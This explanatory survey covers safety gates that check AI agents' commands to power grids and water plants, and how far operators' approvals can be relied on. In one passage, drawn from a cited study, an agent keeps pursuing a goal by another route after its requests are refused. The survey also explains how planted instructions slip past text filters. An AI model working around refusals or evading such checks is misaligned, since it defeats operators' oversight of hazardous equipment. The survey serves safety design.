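Rafy's TwinGridShield, a preprint from August 2026, applies this idea to power grids. The agent has no login for the equipment. It can submit four types of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some demand, or do nothing. The gate then applies this rule:

release = (the command fits the allowed format) AND (the predicted next state is in the safe set)

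The format check rejects a command that names a line that doesn't exist, or one that would disconnect 300% of a town's demand. The safe set contains every state of the network that meets all the limits engineers have written into the gate:

- The network is still in one piece, and the equations for it have a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator runs between its minimum and maximum output.
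- The disconnected demand stays within an allowance, with a separate allowance for critical loads.

If a command fails this check, the gate sends nothing to the equipment. It lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the matter to an operator or a separately certified controller. A specific reason, such as "would overload line 7", is more useful to an operator than a bare refusal.

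### Predicting the flows

TwinGridShield predicts the next state with DC power flow, a standard simplified calculation of how power spreads through a network. Grids run on alternating current, and the name refers only to the equations, which resemble those for a direct-current circuit. The voltage at each point of the grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. When power flows along a line, the two ends are slightly out of step. Engineers express this gap as an angle, and DC power flow treats the power on the line as proportional to it:

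flow = b × (angle at the sending end − angle at the receiving end)

Here b is the line's susceptance, which measures how readily it carries power. At each junction, called a bus, the power arriving has to equal the power leaving. If the gate knows the generation and demand at every bus, it can solve these equations for the angles and then calculate the flow on every line. For a whole network, the equations are:

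f = BAθ and p = Aᵀf

The list θ holds the angles, f holds the flows, and p holds the power that each bus supplies or takes. The matrix A records which buses each line connects, and B holds the susceptances.

Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 60 MW each into a town, and b is 20 MW per degree for each line. The angle across them is 3 degrees, since 20 × 3 = 60. An agent proposes opening one line so that a crew can work on it. The town still needs 120 MW, so the other line has to carry all of it, and the angle across that line grows to 6 degrees. If the line's rating is 100 MW, the gate refuses the command.

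An operator could do that sum in her head, but it gets harder with a third, weaker line that has a b of 10. The three lines then carry 48, 48 and 24 MW. If the agent opens one of the strong lines, the angle grows to 4 degrees, so the remaining strong line carries 80 MW and the weak one 40 MW. The strong line is well within its rating, but if the weak line's rating is 35 MW, the command overloads it. In a large network, the same calculation can identify an overloaded line even if it is far from the breaker.

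### What the guarantee assumes

Rafy proves that the gate never releases a command that would take the network outside the safe set, as long as three assumptions hold:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The model exactly predicts the quantities to which the limits apply.

The proof is that the first two assumptions prevent any command from bypassing the gate, the gate releases a command only if the predicted state is safe, and the third assumption makes the predicted state match the real one. A utility can enforce the first two assumptions by controlling access to the equipment, as it would for the broker, but the third never holds exactly on a real grid.

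The guarantee also covers only the limits entered in the model. Suppose the remaining line's true rating is 100 MW but the model lists 125 MW, perhaps because nobody lowered the winter rating for summer. The gate correctly predicts a flow of 120 MW, compares it with 125 MW and releases the command, and the line carries 20% more than it safely can. All three assumptions held, so the proof was valid, but the safe set was wrong.

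### Testing the gate against its own model

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard small test case with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. Each of the 1,000 trials varied the demand and submitted one proposed action to the gate. A random source made the proposals, not a language model. It chose an unsafe action with 84% probability in 500 "attacked" trials and 6% in 500 ordinary ones, drawing the unsafe actions from the eight most severe available. Rafy chose the 84%, so it doesn't indicate how often planted text would mislead a real agent.

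In the attacked trials, the source made 421 unsafe proposals. The same proposals then went through four different arrangements:

| Check before execution | Unsafe commands executed in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format check only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped none of the unsafe commands because they were all well formed. The text filter caught planted instructions with obvious wording but missed those that were disguised or hidden in a procedure.

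TwinGridShield refused 461 commands across all trials, including the ordinary ones. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have split the network, and 65 would have disconnected too much demand. It refused no safe command, and half of its decisions took 0.18 milliseconds or less.

The zero shows only that the software follows its own rule. Rafy used the same DC model, demand figures and ratings to gate commands and to score which ones were unsafe. The model leaves out voltage, for example, so both the gate and the scoring would treat a command that caused a dangerous voltage as safe. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment, with errors in the model, as the main test.

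### What happens when the model is wrong

In the second experiment, the gate kept its original model while the simulated network changed. In one version, the real demand at each bus was randomly higher or lower than the gate's figure. In the other, every real rating was lower than in the model.

| Size of error | Unsafe actions accepted: demand wrong by up to this much | Unsafe actions accepted: real ratings lower by this much |
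|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The 20% rating error is the same as in the two-line example, where the model lists 125 MW for a line that can carry 100 MW. With this error, the gate accepted about 30% of the unsafe actions. Rating errors had more effect than demand errors because they were all in the same direction, while demand errors at different buses partly cancelled out. A real utility is more likely to have a few wrong ratings among many correct ones, so 30% is probably closer to a bad case than a typical one.

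The gate still never refused a safe action at any level of error. For errors in the ratings, this was inevitable, because lowering the real limits can only make more actions unsafe. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how many safe commands a more cautious gate would block.

### Testing against a separate simulator

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) used one model for the check and another for the test, working with an emulated version of SWaT, a water treatment testbed. Their gate checks changes to network addresses rather than pump commands. These changes make a plant harder for an intruder to map but can delay messages to the controllers. Much like TwinGridShield, the gate checks whether the action would push a tank level or the water's acidity past a limit.

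The gate's forecasts come from a neural network trained on plant records. The test plant is a separate simulator built from the equipment's documented performance, so it can expose errors in the forecasts.

To allow for those errors, the gate checks the forecast against a narrower range than the permitted one. It cuts the permitted range by 20%, half from each end, then takes off a further allowance at each end that covered the forecast error in 99% of past cases. This leaves 72% of the permitted range. One tank's level has to stay between 500 and 800 mm, so the gate clears an action only if the forecast stays between 542 and 758 mm.

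The plant broke no limit in 50 runs, though so few runs cannot rule out occasional failures. The closest comparable scheme, which had no such check, produced five violations. The gate refused about 10% of actions once the program proposing them had finished learning. These refusals did little harm here, because each one only left the old addresses in place for longer. Refusing a needed chlorine correction could do more harm.

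Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also check the measurements by comparing the water entering and leaving a tank with the change in its level. If a valve lets in 2.5 cubic metres an hour and a pump removes 1.8, the tank should gain 0.7. If the level sensor shows no change, the discrepancy is twice the alarm threshold of 0.35. This check could also detect the stuck flow meter from the chlorine example, provided that the water passes through a tank with a working level sensor, but it would not detect an attacker who falsified the level readings and the command records consistently.

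### Blocking a command or changing it

Both gates are examples of *shielding*, a technique from reinforcement learning in which software blocks a learning program's unsafe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that calculates the risk of every action in every state beforehand and removes any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one in a hundred or one in a thousand. This is practical in the paper's small grid worlds, but a power network has far too many possible states, so a shield there usually simulates each action when the agent proposes it.

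In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a runtime safety shield in Grid2Op, a simulator for research on grid control. Each run began with a line out of service and lasted at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% of rating | 0 |
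| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, but the peak loading still averaged 14% above the rating. An outage can overload lines before the controller acts, and blocking its next bad action doesn't relieve them. The two-level controller did best largely because it proposed better actions, so the shield rarely had to intervene. These figures call for some caution because Malik's preprint is roughly edited and describes what happens after a refusal in two different ways.

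*Control barrier functions* change an unsafe command instead of refusing it. They use a quantity h that is positive inside a limit and zero at it, and require that:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. If a tank must stay above 2 metres, h can be the level minus 2. With α at 0.1 per minute, the level may fall by up to 10 cm a minute when it is at 3 metres, but by only 1 cm a minute at 2.1 metres. If the level is at 2.1 metres and an agent requests a pump speed that would lower it by 5 cm a minute, the filter substitutes the nearest speed that keeps the fall within 1 cm a minute. Far from the limit, the filter does not change the agent's commands.

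Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, built such a filter for voltage and frequency. For voltage they use h = (v − 0.95) × (1.05 − v), where v is the voltage as a fraction of its normal value. On a simulated network with ten generators, a 20% rise in demand made the voltage collapse after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the simulation ran to the end, although the voltage still left its permitted band. The filter can use only what the generators can deliver, and when that isn't enough, its result is a "best effort".

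Albustami and colleagues could prove safety only for much milder events, in which demand rose by 2% and stayed within 1% of the forecast. They could not finish preparing the calculation for a 140-bus network in a practical time, so the method is not yet practical for a large utility's grid.

A filter of this kind suits pump speeds and set points, which can be adjusted slightly to a safer value. A breaker is either open or closed, so a gate can only release or refuse the command. If the filter changes a command after people have signed it, the broker's contract check should reject the new version because it is no longer what they approved. A utility could run the filter before anyone signs, or sign a range of values and keep the filter's output within it.

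### Tests with real language models

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several checks on commands from real language models. They tested them on a simulated chemical reactor and distillation column, so the results apply only loosely to power and water systems. In 18 of their 20 equipment-failure scenarios, the plant shut down if no agent intervened.

A well-formed command can make a fault worse. In one scenario, a drum that held liquid for the column was leaking. With no check on its commands, the agent lowered the drum's target level, so the control loop drew out even more liquid. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent acted. When a simulation checked its proposals, the agent instead reduced the plant's throughput and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

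The simulation predicted the next 30 minutes. Another option used rules that required the agent to cite trusted evidence, have the necessary authority and follow the written procedure, but did not predict the command's physical effect. A third had the language model review its own proposal in a separate call.

| Check | Shutdowns: GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | Shutdowns: GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | Shutdowns: Llama 3.2 3B, decisions only at new events |
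|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model review | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Simulation helped most when the agent could keep intervening, and so had more chances to do damage. The rules did at least as well in these three columns, even though they don't model the plant's physics. The rules may have helped Llama by steering it towards usable commands. With another model, Qwen3 8B, there were eight shutdowns with the rules and seven with no check. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that none of the checks was best overall. They ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance.

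The language-model review worsened the results in two of the three columns, which is a reason to leave the prediction to conventional software. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for grid control rooms, the language model chooses which tools to run and explains the results, but conventional software calculates every number the operator sees.

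Two features of the Vyas and Mercangöz tests favoured the simulation. The simulation was an exact copy of the test plant, as in Rafy's first experiment, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent and the checks ran. With GPT-5 nano, a decision checked by simulation took about two minutes on average. With Mistral 7B on the team's own computer, it took nearly seven minutes, about as long as the plant took to shut down after one of the pump failures. A real plant would need a deadline for each decision. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes another design for language-model agents, in which control passes to the safety system if the agents find no safe plan in time.

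### Predicting pressure, tank levels and chlorine

The usual tool for this in the water sector is EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It calculates the flow in every pipe and the pressure at every junction from the demand, the pipes' resistance and the pumps' performance. It then updates the tank levels and repeats the calculation for the next time step.

*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) uses EPANET to simulate a district of Amman and flags pressures below 20 metres or above 60 (a pressure of 20 metres can push water 20 metres up a pipe). A language model then writes a report on the network's condition. The system doesn't yet control anything on its own, but a gate could run the same simulation and refuse a pump command that would break these limits.

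A gate for a water system has to check further ahead than a power-flow check does, because tank levels change slowly. Suppose a tank has an area of 500 square metres and a level of 3 metres, which must not fall below 2. An agent proposes to stop the pump that fills it for three hours while electricity is expensive. The town draws 200 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls by 0.4 metres an hour. After 15 minutes it is at 2.9 metres, so a gate that checks only that far ahead will release the command. After three hours it would be at 1.8 metres. A gate that simulates the full three hours would reject the command, but could accept a two-hour stop, which would leave the tank at 2.2 metres.

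Demand forecasts are never exact. *Optimal Pump Control for Water Distribution Networks via Data-based Distributional Robustness* (2020) tested pump schedules against 100 random sets of forecast errors, with a standard deviation of 20% of demand. More cautious schedules kept the tanks above their minimum but pumped more water and ran less efficiently. Low pressure also complicates the forecast, because customers then receive less water than they want. *WaterAdmin* (2026), which tests AI agents on an EPANET example network with 97 nodes, uses a setting that accounts for this shortfall. Without that setting, a gate would check commands as if every customer still had a full supply.

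Chlorine is harder to predict than pressure, because it decays on its way through the pipes. A common approximation is:

concentration after time t = starting concentration × e^(−Kt)

*Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage* (2024) cites published values of K, the chlorine decay rate, from 0.1 to 17 per day. If water leaves the works with 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, the lowest value gives 0.98 milligrams per litre after six hours and the highest gives 0.01. Much of that range comes from differences between waters and tanks, so a utility would have to measure its own value. It would also have few readings to check the result against, because networks have very few water-quality sensors, as *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics* (2015) points out.

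Pump commands also affect chlorine levels. In *Quality-Aware Hydraulic Control in Drinking Water Networks via Controllability Proxies* (2024), changing the pump schedule changed which parts of a network received enough chlorine. An agent's command could therefore satisfy every limit on pressure and tank level and still leave a district short of chlorine hours later. Adding more chlorine at the treatment works is not always a solution, because chlorine also forms harmful by-products. *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks* (2024) sets a minimum and a maximum chlorine concentration and also limits the by-products. It treats the chlorine in a tank as uncontrollable while the tank is emptying, so a gate would have to check the concentration while the tank is still filling.

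### What a single-step check misses

DC power flow assumes that the voltage is normal everywhere. If the remaining line in the two-line example were rated at 150 MW, a flow of 120 MW would pass the check, but the heavier load on the line could pull the town's voltage below its permitted minimum. A full AC power flow would show this, but it needs more computing and more data.

Both calculations describe the network after it has settled. Before then, frequency or voltage can briefly cross a limit, and a relay may trip before the network reaches the state the gate predicted. In a 1.5-second simulation by Albustami and colleagues of the sudden loss of a generator, the frequency left its permitted band with or without the filter. Predicting such swings requires a dynamic simulation with models of the generators and their controllers.

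TwinGridShield doesn't check N-1 security either, so it would let a town depend on a single line. It could check this by repeating its calculation with each remaining line removed in turn, which for the 14-bus network would mean 19 more calculations and probably take only a few milliseconds. But a gate that refused every command leaving a town on one line would also block ordinary maintenance, so somebody has to decide when the risk is acceptable.

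Separate commands can also conflict, as they did at the two pumping stations. If two agents each propose opening one of the two lines, each proposal can pass the check on its own. The gate therefore has to handle one command at a time, or include in each check every released command whose effect does not yet show in the measurements.

Looking several steps ahead helps catch slower effects. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that intervenes if an action would lead to an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps. The number of steps has to suit the plant. In one of the Vyas and Mercangöz scenarios, an unchecked agent made a series of adjustments that shut the plant down after almost four hours, by which time the original fault had gone. A 30-minute forecast of the first adjustment would have ended long before the shutdown, although the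 agent with the simulation check did avoid it.

Some harmful changes don't appear in a physical model. In the earlier sequence that left a works dosing without its chlorine analyser, the predicted dose never changes, so a hydraulic model would pass every step. The authorisation policy still needs its rules against such combinations of steps.

### Margins and wrongly blocked commands

A utility can allow for errors in the model by setting the gate's limits below the equipment's listed ratings. The table shows the effect of a 20% margin in the two-line example, where the remaining line can actually carry 100 MW.

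| Flow after the switching | Model lists 125 MW, no margin | Model lists 125 MW, 20% margin | Model lists 100 MW, no margin | Model lists 100 MW, 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW, safe | Releases | Releases | Releases | Releases |
| 90 MW, safe | Releases | Releases | Releases | Refuses, wrongly |
| 120 MW, unsafe | Releases, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The margin exactly offsets the error in the wrong rating. If the rating was already correct, the margin blocks a safe command and keeps the agent from using a fifth of the line's capacity. Rafy acknowledges this kind of trade-off and leaves it to the utility's operating policy.

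Past operations can help a utility choose the margin. SCADA records the flows before and after a crew switches a line, so engineers can run the same switching through the model and compare its predictions with the recorded flows. If the predictions were within 6 MW in 99% of cases, 6 MW is a reasonable starting margin for flow. This comparison won't reveal a wrong rating, because SCADA doesn't measure ratings. Engineers have to check those against the equipment itself, and Rafy's results suggest doing that first.

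The harm from wrongly blocking a command depends on what happens without it. Refusing a maintenance switching operation leaves a crew waiting, while refusing to disconnect demand in an emergency could lead to a blackout. TwinGridShield requires the next state to meet every limit, so in an emergency it can block an action that would help. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW is already carrying 130 MW, and the agent proposes an action that would reduce this to 110 MW. The gate refuses it because 110 MW is still above the rating. Rafy's experiment with model errors left out cases like this, in which the network was already beyond its limits. They made up 159 of the 1,000 trials at the 20% rating error.

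The simulation check that Vyas and Mercangöz tested deals with this by also predicting what happens if the agent does nothing. It gives priority to an action that restores normal operation. If the agent proposes none, the check can release the best partial remedy, provided that it improves on doing nothing. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, only 3% of its first proposals passed the test of full recovery, so a gate with that test alone would have blocked nearly all of them.

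Automatically releasing commands that only partly correct a problem is risky because it relaxes the limits when the plant is in an unusual state and the model is least reliable. Where there is time, a utility could have the gate block such commands by default and show the operator the model's predictions with and without the command.

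## How reliable human approval is

When a gate refers a command to an operator, the utility relies on her to notice something the software could not. She may well do so if she has time and a good view of the plant, but if she has already approved forty similar commands that day and all were fine, she may only glance at the next one.

### What an approver needs

Suppose an AI agent proposes opening one of the two power lines into a town so that a crew can work on it, and the shift operator has to approve the command. Her approval is a real check only if she would probably have refused a bad proposal. To do that, she needs time, independent information, competence and the freedom to refuse.

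Ten seconds is enough time for an operator to read "open breaker 214" but not to check it. To do that, she has to look up the load on the other line, the register of permits and the forecast for the next few hours, which may be in different places. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, describes operators who work with shrinking safety margins and have to search many separate systems for what they need.

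The person approving an action needs a source of information other than the agent. If she reads only the agent's summary, she can check only whether it makes sense. A second screen fed by the same data doesn't help much, as the frozen alarms in the 2003 blackout showed. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. A phone call to the crew would also count.

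A competent approver knows the network well enough to predict what the command will do, and knows the agent well enough to recognise its usual mistakes. An operator who has not planned a switching sequence herself for two years may no longer know the network that well.

Finally, refusing has to be safe for the plant and carry little penalty for the operator. If her manager counts refusals as delays, she will refuse less often. A refusal also has to stop the agent from pursuing the same effect another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. A gate can help by showing the operator, alongside each new proposal, any she has already refused that would have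 had the same effect.

### Where there is time to approve

A person can approve a command in time only if:

time to notice + time to check + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a line is overloaded and can stay that way for 20 minutes before it sags too far. The operator notices the agent's proposal after 3 minutes, checks it for 8, decides in 1, and the switching takes 2. That leaves 6 minutes to spare. If she spends the first 10 minutes on the telephone about another fault and notices the proposal only then, she misses the deadline by a minute.

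In an experiment described below, members of the public who approved every action of a simulated assistant spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. These were simple requests such as booking a taxi, so 8 seconds is roughly the least time a person could need. The two minutes in the table is an assumed time for a routine check of a set point.

| Action | Time the process allows | Time to approve | Can a person approve each one? |
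|---|---|---|---|
| A relay trips a faulty line | Fractions of a second | At least 8 seconds | No |
| Automatic generation control adjusts generators | Up to 6 seconds | At least 8 seconds | No |
| An agent changes a chlorine target every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | For a while, but not for a whole shift |
| An agent relieves an overloaded line | 20 minutes | 14 minutes, including the switching | Only if she is free |
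| An agent opens a line for planned maintenance | Hours | 14 minutes, including the switching | Yes |

At 8 seconds each, approving the 14,400 or more daily cycles of generation control would take at least 32 hours of work every day.

Approval also becomes slow well before the approver runs out of hours. If proposals arrive at random and some take much longer to judge than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from proposal to decision:

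average time = s ÷ (1 − load)

Here *s* is the average time per decision, and the load is the share of her time spent on decisions. With two minutes per decision and 12 proposals an hour, the load is 0.4 and an average proposal takes 3.3 minutes, including the wait. At 24 an hour it takes 10 minutes, and at 27 an hour it takes 20. An agent is likely to make the most proposals during a disturbance, when a delay does the most harm.

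### The Oldsmar incident

Oldsmar, Florida, is the example people cite most often in favour of keeping a human watching. Its waterworks supplied about 15,000 people. On 5 February 2021, an operator there saw the cursor moving on his screen. According to the county sheriff, somebody had connected through remote-access software and raised the set point for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The works added small amounts of this chemical, also called lye, to make the water less acidic, but 111 times the normal dose could have injured people. The operator put the set point back at once, and the sheriff said that the public was never in danger.

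There is now serious doubt about whether anyone broke in. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the event, said publicly that the employee who reported it had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said its investigation could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was the cause. US agencies had treated the event as an intrusion in an advisory issued within days, and much of the later writing on water security repeats that version.

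Either way, a person who happened to be looking at the screen noticed the wrong value and corrected it within minutes. The control system had already accepted the new set point without his approval. If he had been elsewhere in the building, the works would have depended on its other safeguards. Officials said that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers and that acidity alarms would have sounded first, but the incident did not test those alarms.

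A limit in the controller would have been a better defence than relying on the operator to notice the change. If the works never needs more than 200 parts per million, a PLC that rejects any higher setting would have blocked the change whether it came from an intruder, a clumsy employee or an AI agent. The incident is also a single success, so it doesn't show how often operators miss such changes.

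### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on two related problems. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than one should. *Automation bias* means following its advice instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated system for people's attention, which is normal in a control room. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

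In one of the best-known experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people keep a target centred and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults, and the participants were supposed to catch any it missed. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

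Operators whose agent performs steadily for months are in the same position as the 33% group. This is awkward for a utility, which would naturally see steady performance as a reason to rely on the agent more.

A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Both groups could read the same gauges, and the researchers told them the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

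The participants were students with little at stake, so the 65% approval rate for bad proposals may not hold for utility operators. But airline pilots have made similar errors in simulators.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compared wrong advice with missing advice when the automation first failed after a run of correct advice. An operator who approves proposals mainly faces wrong advice, but one who relies on the agent to watch the plant also faces missing advice, which neither an approval step nor a gate can catch.

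### Approving an agent's requests again and again

Newer studies have looked directly at people who approve the actions of AI agents, mostly in software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covered 11,429 reviews of program changes written by AI agents, made by 400 people over seven months. It compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
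|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also left fewer comments, falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The more a reviewer's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall.

The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was sensible. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, but they argue that better code alone would not explain the drop in comments. It might explain some of the drop, since good code needs fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

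The time to review more than tripled, probably because the changes waited longer in a queue, while scrutiny apparently fell. A utility that measured only review time could therefore mistake a backlog for careful review.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

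| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because people who received fewer requests did not judge each one better. Part of the 67% comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category were excluded from that count, leaving the more permissive participants. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that set rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised. A person who approved a lounge pass may have wanted one rather than failed to notice the request. Participants in all three groups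 felt highly in control, so a utility can't rely on its operators' sense of control.

Outside experiments, some people stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on computer files, and flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched on a mode that skips every request. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. People report agents mainly when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't give a failure rate. A control room should at least prevent operators from turning approval off on their own.

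### Operators using AI in control rooms

Research with real grid operators has barely begun to test whether they catch bad advice. Much of this research is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. The project considers three arrangements: full human control, humans and AI learning from each other, and full AI control.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, a tool in TenneT's control room that proposes ways to prevent overloaded lines during the next 24 hours. It offers the operator several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single answer to accept or reject. This is meant to prevent operators from trusting the tool too much or too little. The operator makes every decision and carries it out.

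*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four completed all 11 without help. Three then worked freely on larger tasks. They rated the workload at zero out of 100 and the tool's usability at 92. Average trust in the tool among all eight was 69.

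The sample was as complete as it could be for this tool, but it included only eight people, and several of the researchers work for TenneT. More importantly, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The study therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions comfortably, but not whether they would reject a bad option. Viebahn and colleagues also note that results might differ in a more stressful situation.

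In the recordings, the last two steps were to open a drawing of the substation and read the exact switching actions. Operators sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the actions. Experts work this way, and it usually saves time. But if an agent proposed a familiar plan with one breaker changed, the change would show in the drawing, and an operator who skipped it could approve the plan without noticing.

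The project has prepared for harder tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report to September 2025, lists 62 measures and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks, with procedures for assessing trust and workload. It gives no results from operators. AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function among the parts of AINETUS, its assistant for grid operators. The project has since released AINETUS as open-source software, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Earlier research cited by Leyli-abadi and colleagues proposed such alarms so that an agent would warn operators in advance when it had little confidence in its next action. This would direct operators' attention well if the agent's confidence were a good guide to its errors, but an agent that was confident and wrong would raise no alarm.

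*Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a student thesis on energy control rooms, suggests that operators' trust in an AI system forms before anyone installs it. This finding is based on three interviews, so it is a hypothesis at best. No published experiment appears to have measured how often grid or water operators approve a wrong command from an AI agent.

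### Estimating the chance of a human error

Without such an experiment, engineers can use methods developed for nuclear power. One is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 2005. It starts from a basic error probability of 1% for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 0.1% for carrying out an action. Judging a proposal is mostly diagnosis. The analyst then multiplies the basic figure by a factor for each condition that makes the task harder.

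| Condition | Multiplier for diagnosis | Error probability if this is the only problem |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 1 | 1% |
| High stress | 2 | 2% |
| Highly complex task | 5 | 5% |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10% |
| Little training or experience | 10 | 10% |
| Poor displays | 10 | 10% |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 | 50% |
| Not enough time | None needed | 100% |

With three or more adverse conditions, simple multiplication can give a probability above 100%, so SPAR-H uses a correction:

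error probability = (N × M) ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

N is the basic probability of error and M is the product of the multipliers. An operator with barely enough time, high stress and poor displays has an M of 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. With N at 0.01, the probability of error is 2 ÷ 2.99, or 67%. These conditions are likely to occur together in an emergency.

HEART, an older British method, estimates the probability of human error for general types of task. It gives about 2% for a routine, well-practised, rapid task and 9% for a fairly simple task done rapidly or with little attention. An approval can move from the first type to the second without any change in the procedure.

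Both methods rely heavily on expert judgement and were designed for people running plants, not people approving an AI system's proposals. The experiments on automation give much worse figures than the basic 1%, partly because their participants were students doing several tasks at once. A utility that uses 1% for its own operators is assuming that none of these problems affects them, and should have measurements to support that.

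An approver who misses 1% of bad proposals reduces the number that get through by a factor of 100, while one who misses half of them only halves it.

A reliable agent gives the person approving its actions very little practice at catching errors. If it sends her five proposals a day and one in a thousand is wrong, she will see about two wrong ones a year among some 1,800, with nothing to distinguish them in advance.

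### The dispute over human approval

CISA and its partner agencies favour keeping a human in the loop, especially for critical actions. They argue that operators supply context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. Context is the strongest of these reasons. An operator may know that a crew has arrived early, that a neighbouring utility has just phoned about a fault, or that a valve sticks in cold weather. The agent's data and the gate's model may include none of this. Operating a breaker or changing a chemical dose can also kill people, so a person should decide whether to take that risk and be able to explain why.

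The opposing argument is that frequent approval becomes a formality. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, and that software should not treat this as growing trust. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for describing how far AI agents in finance can be relied on, argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. A utility would then believe it had a safeguard that barely existed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described a further problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nominally in charge takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

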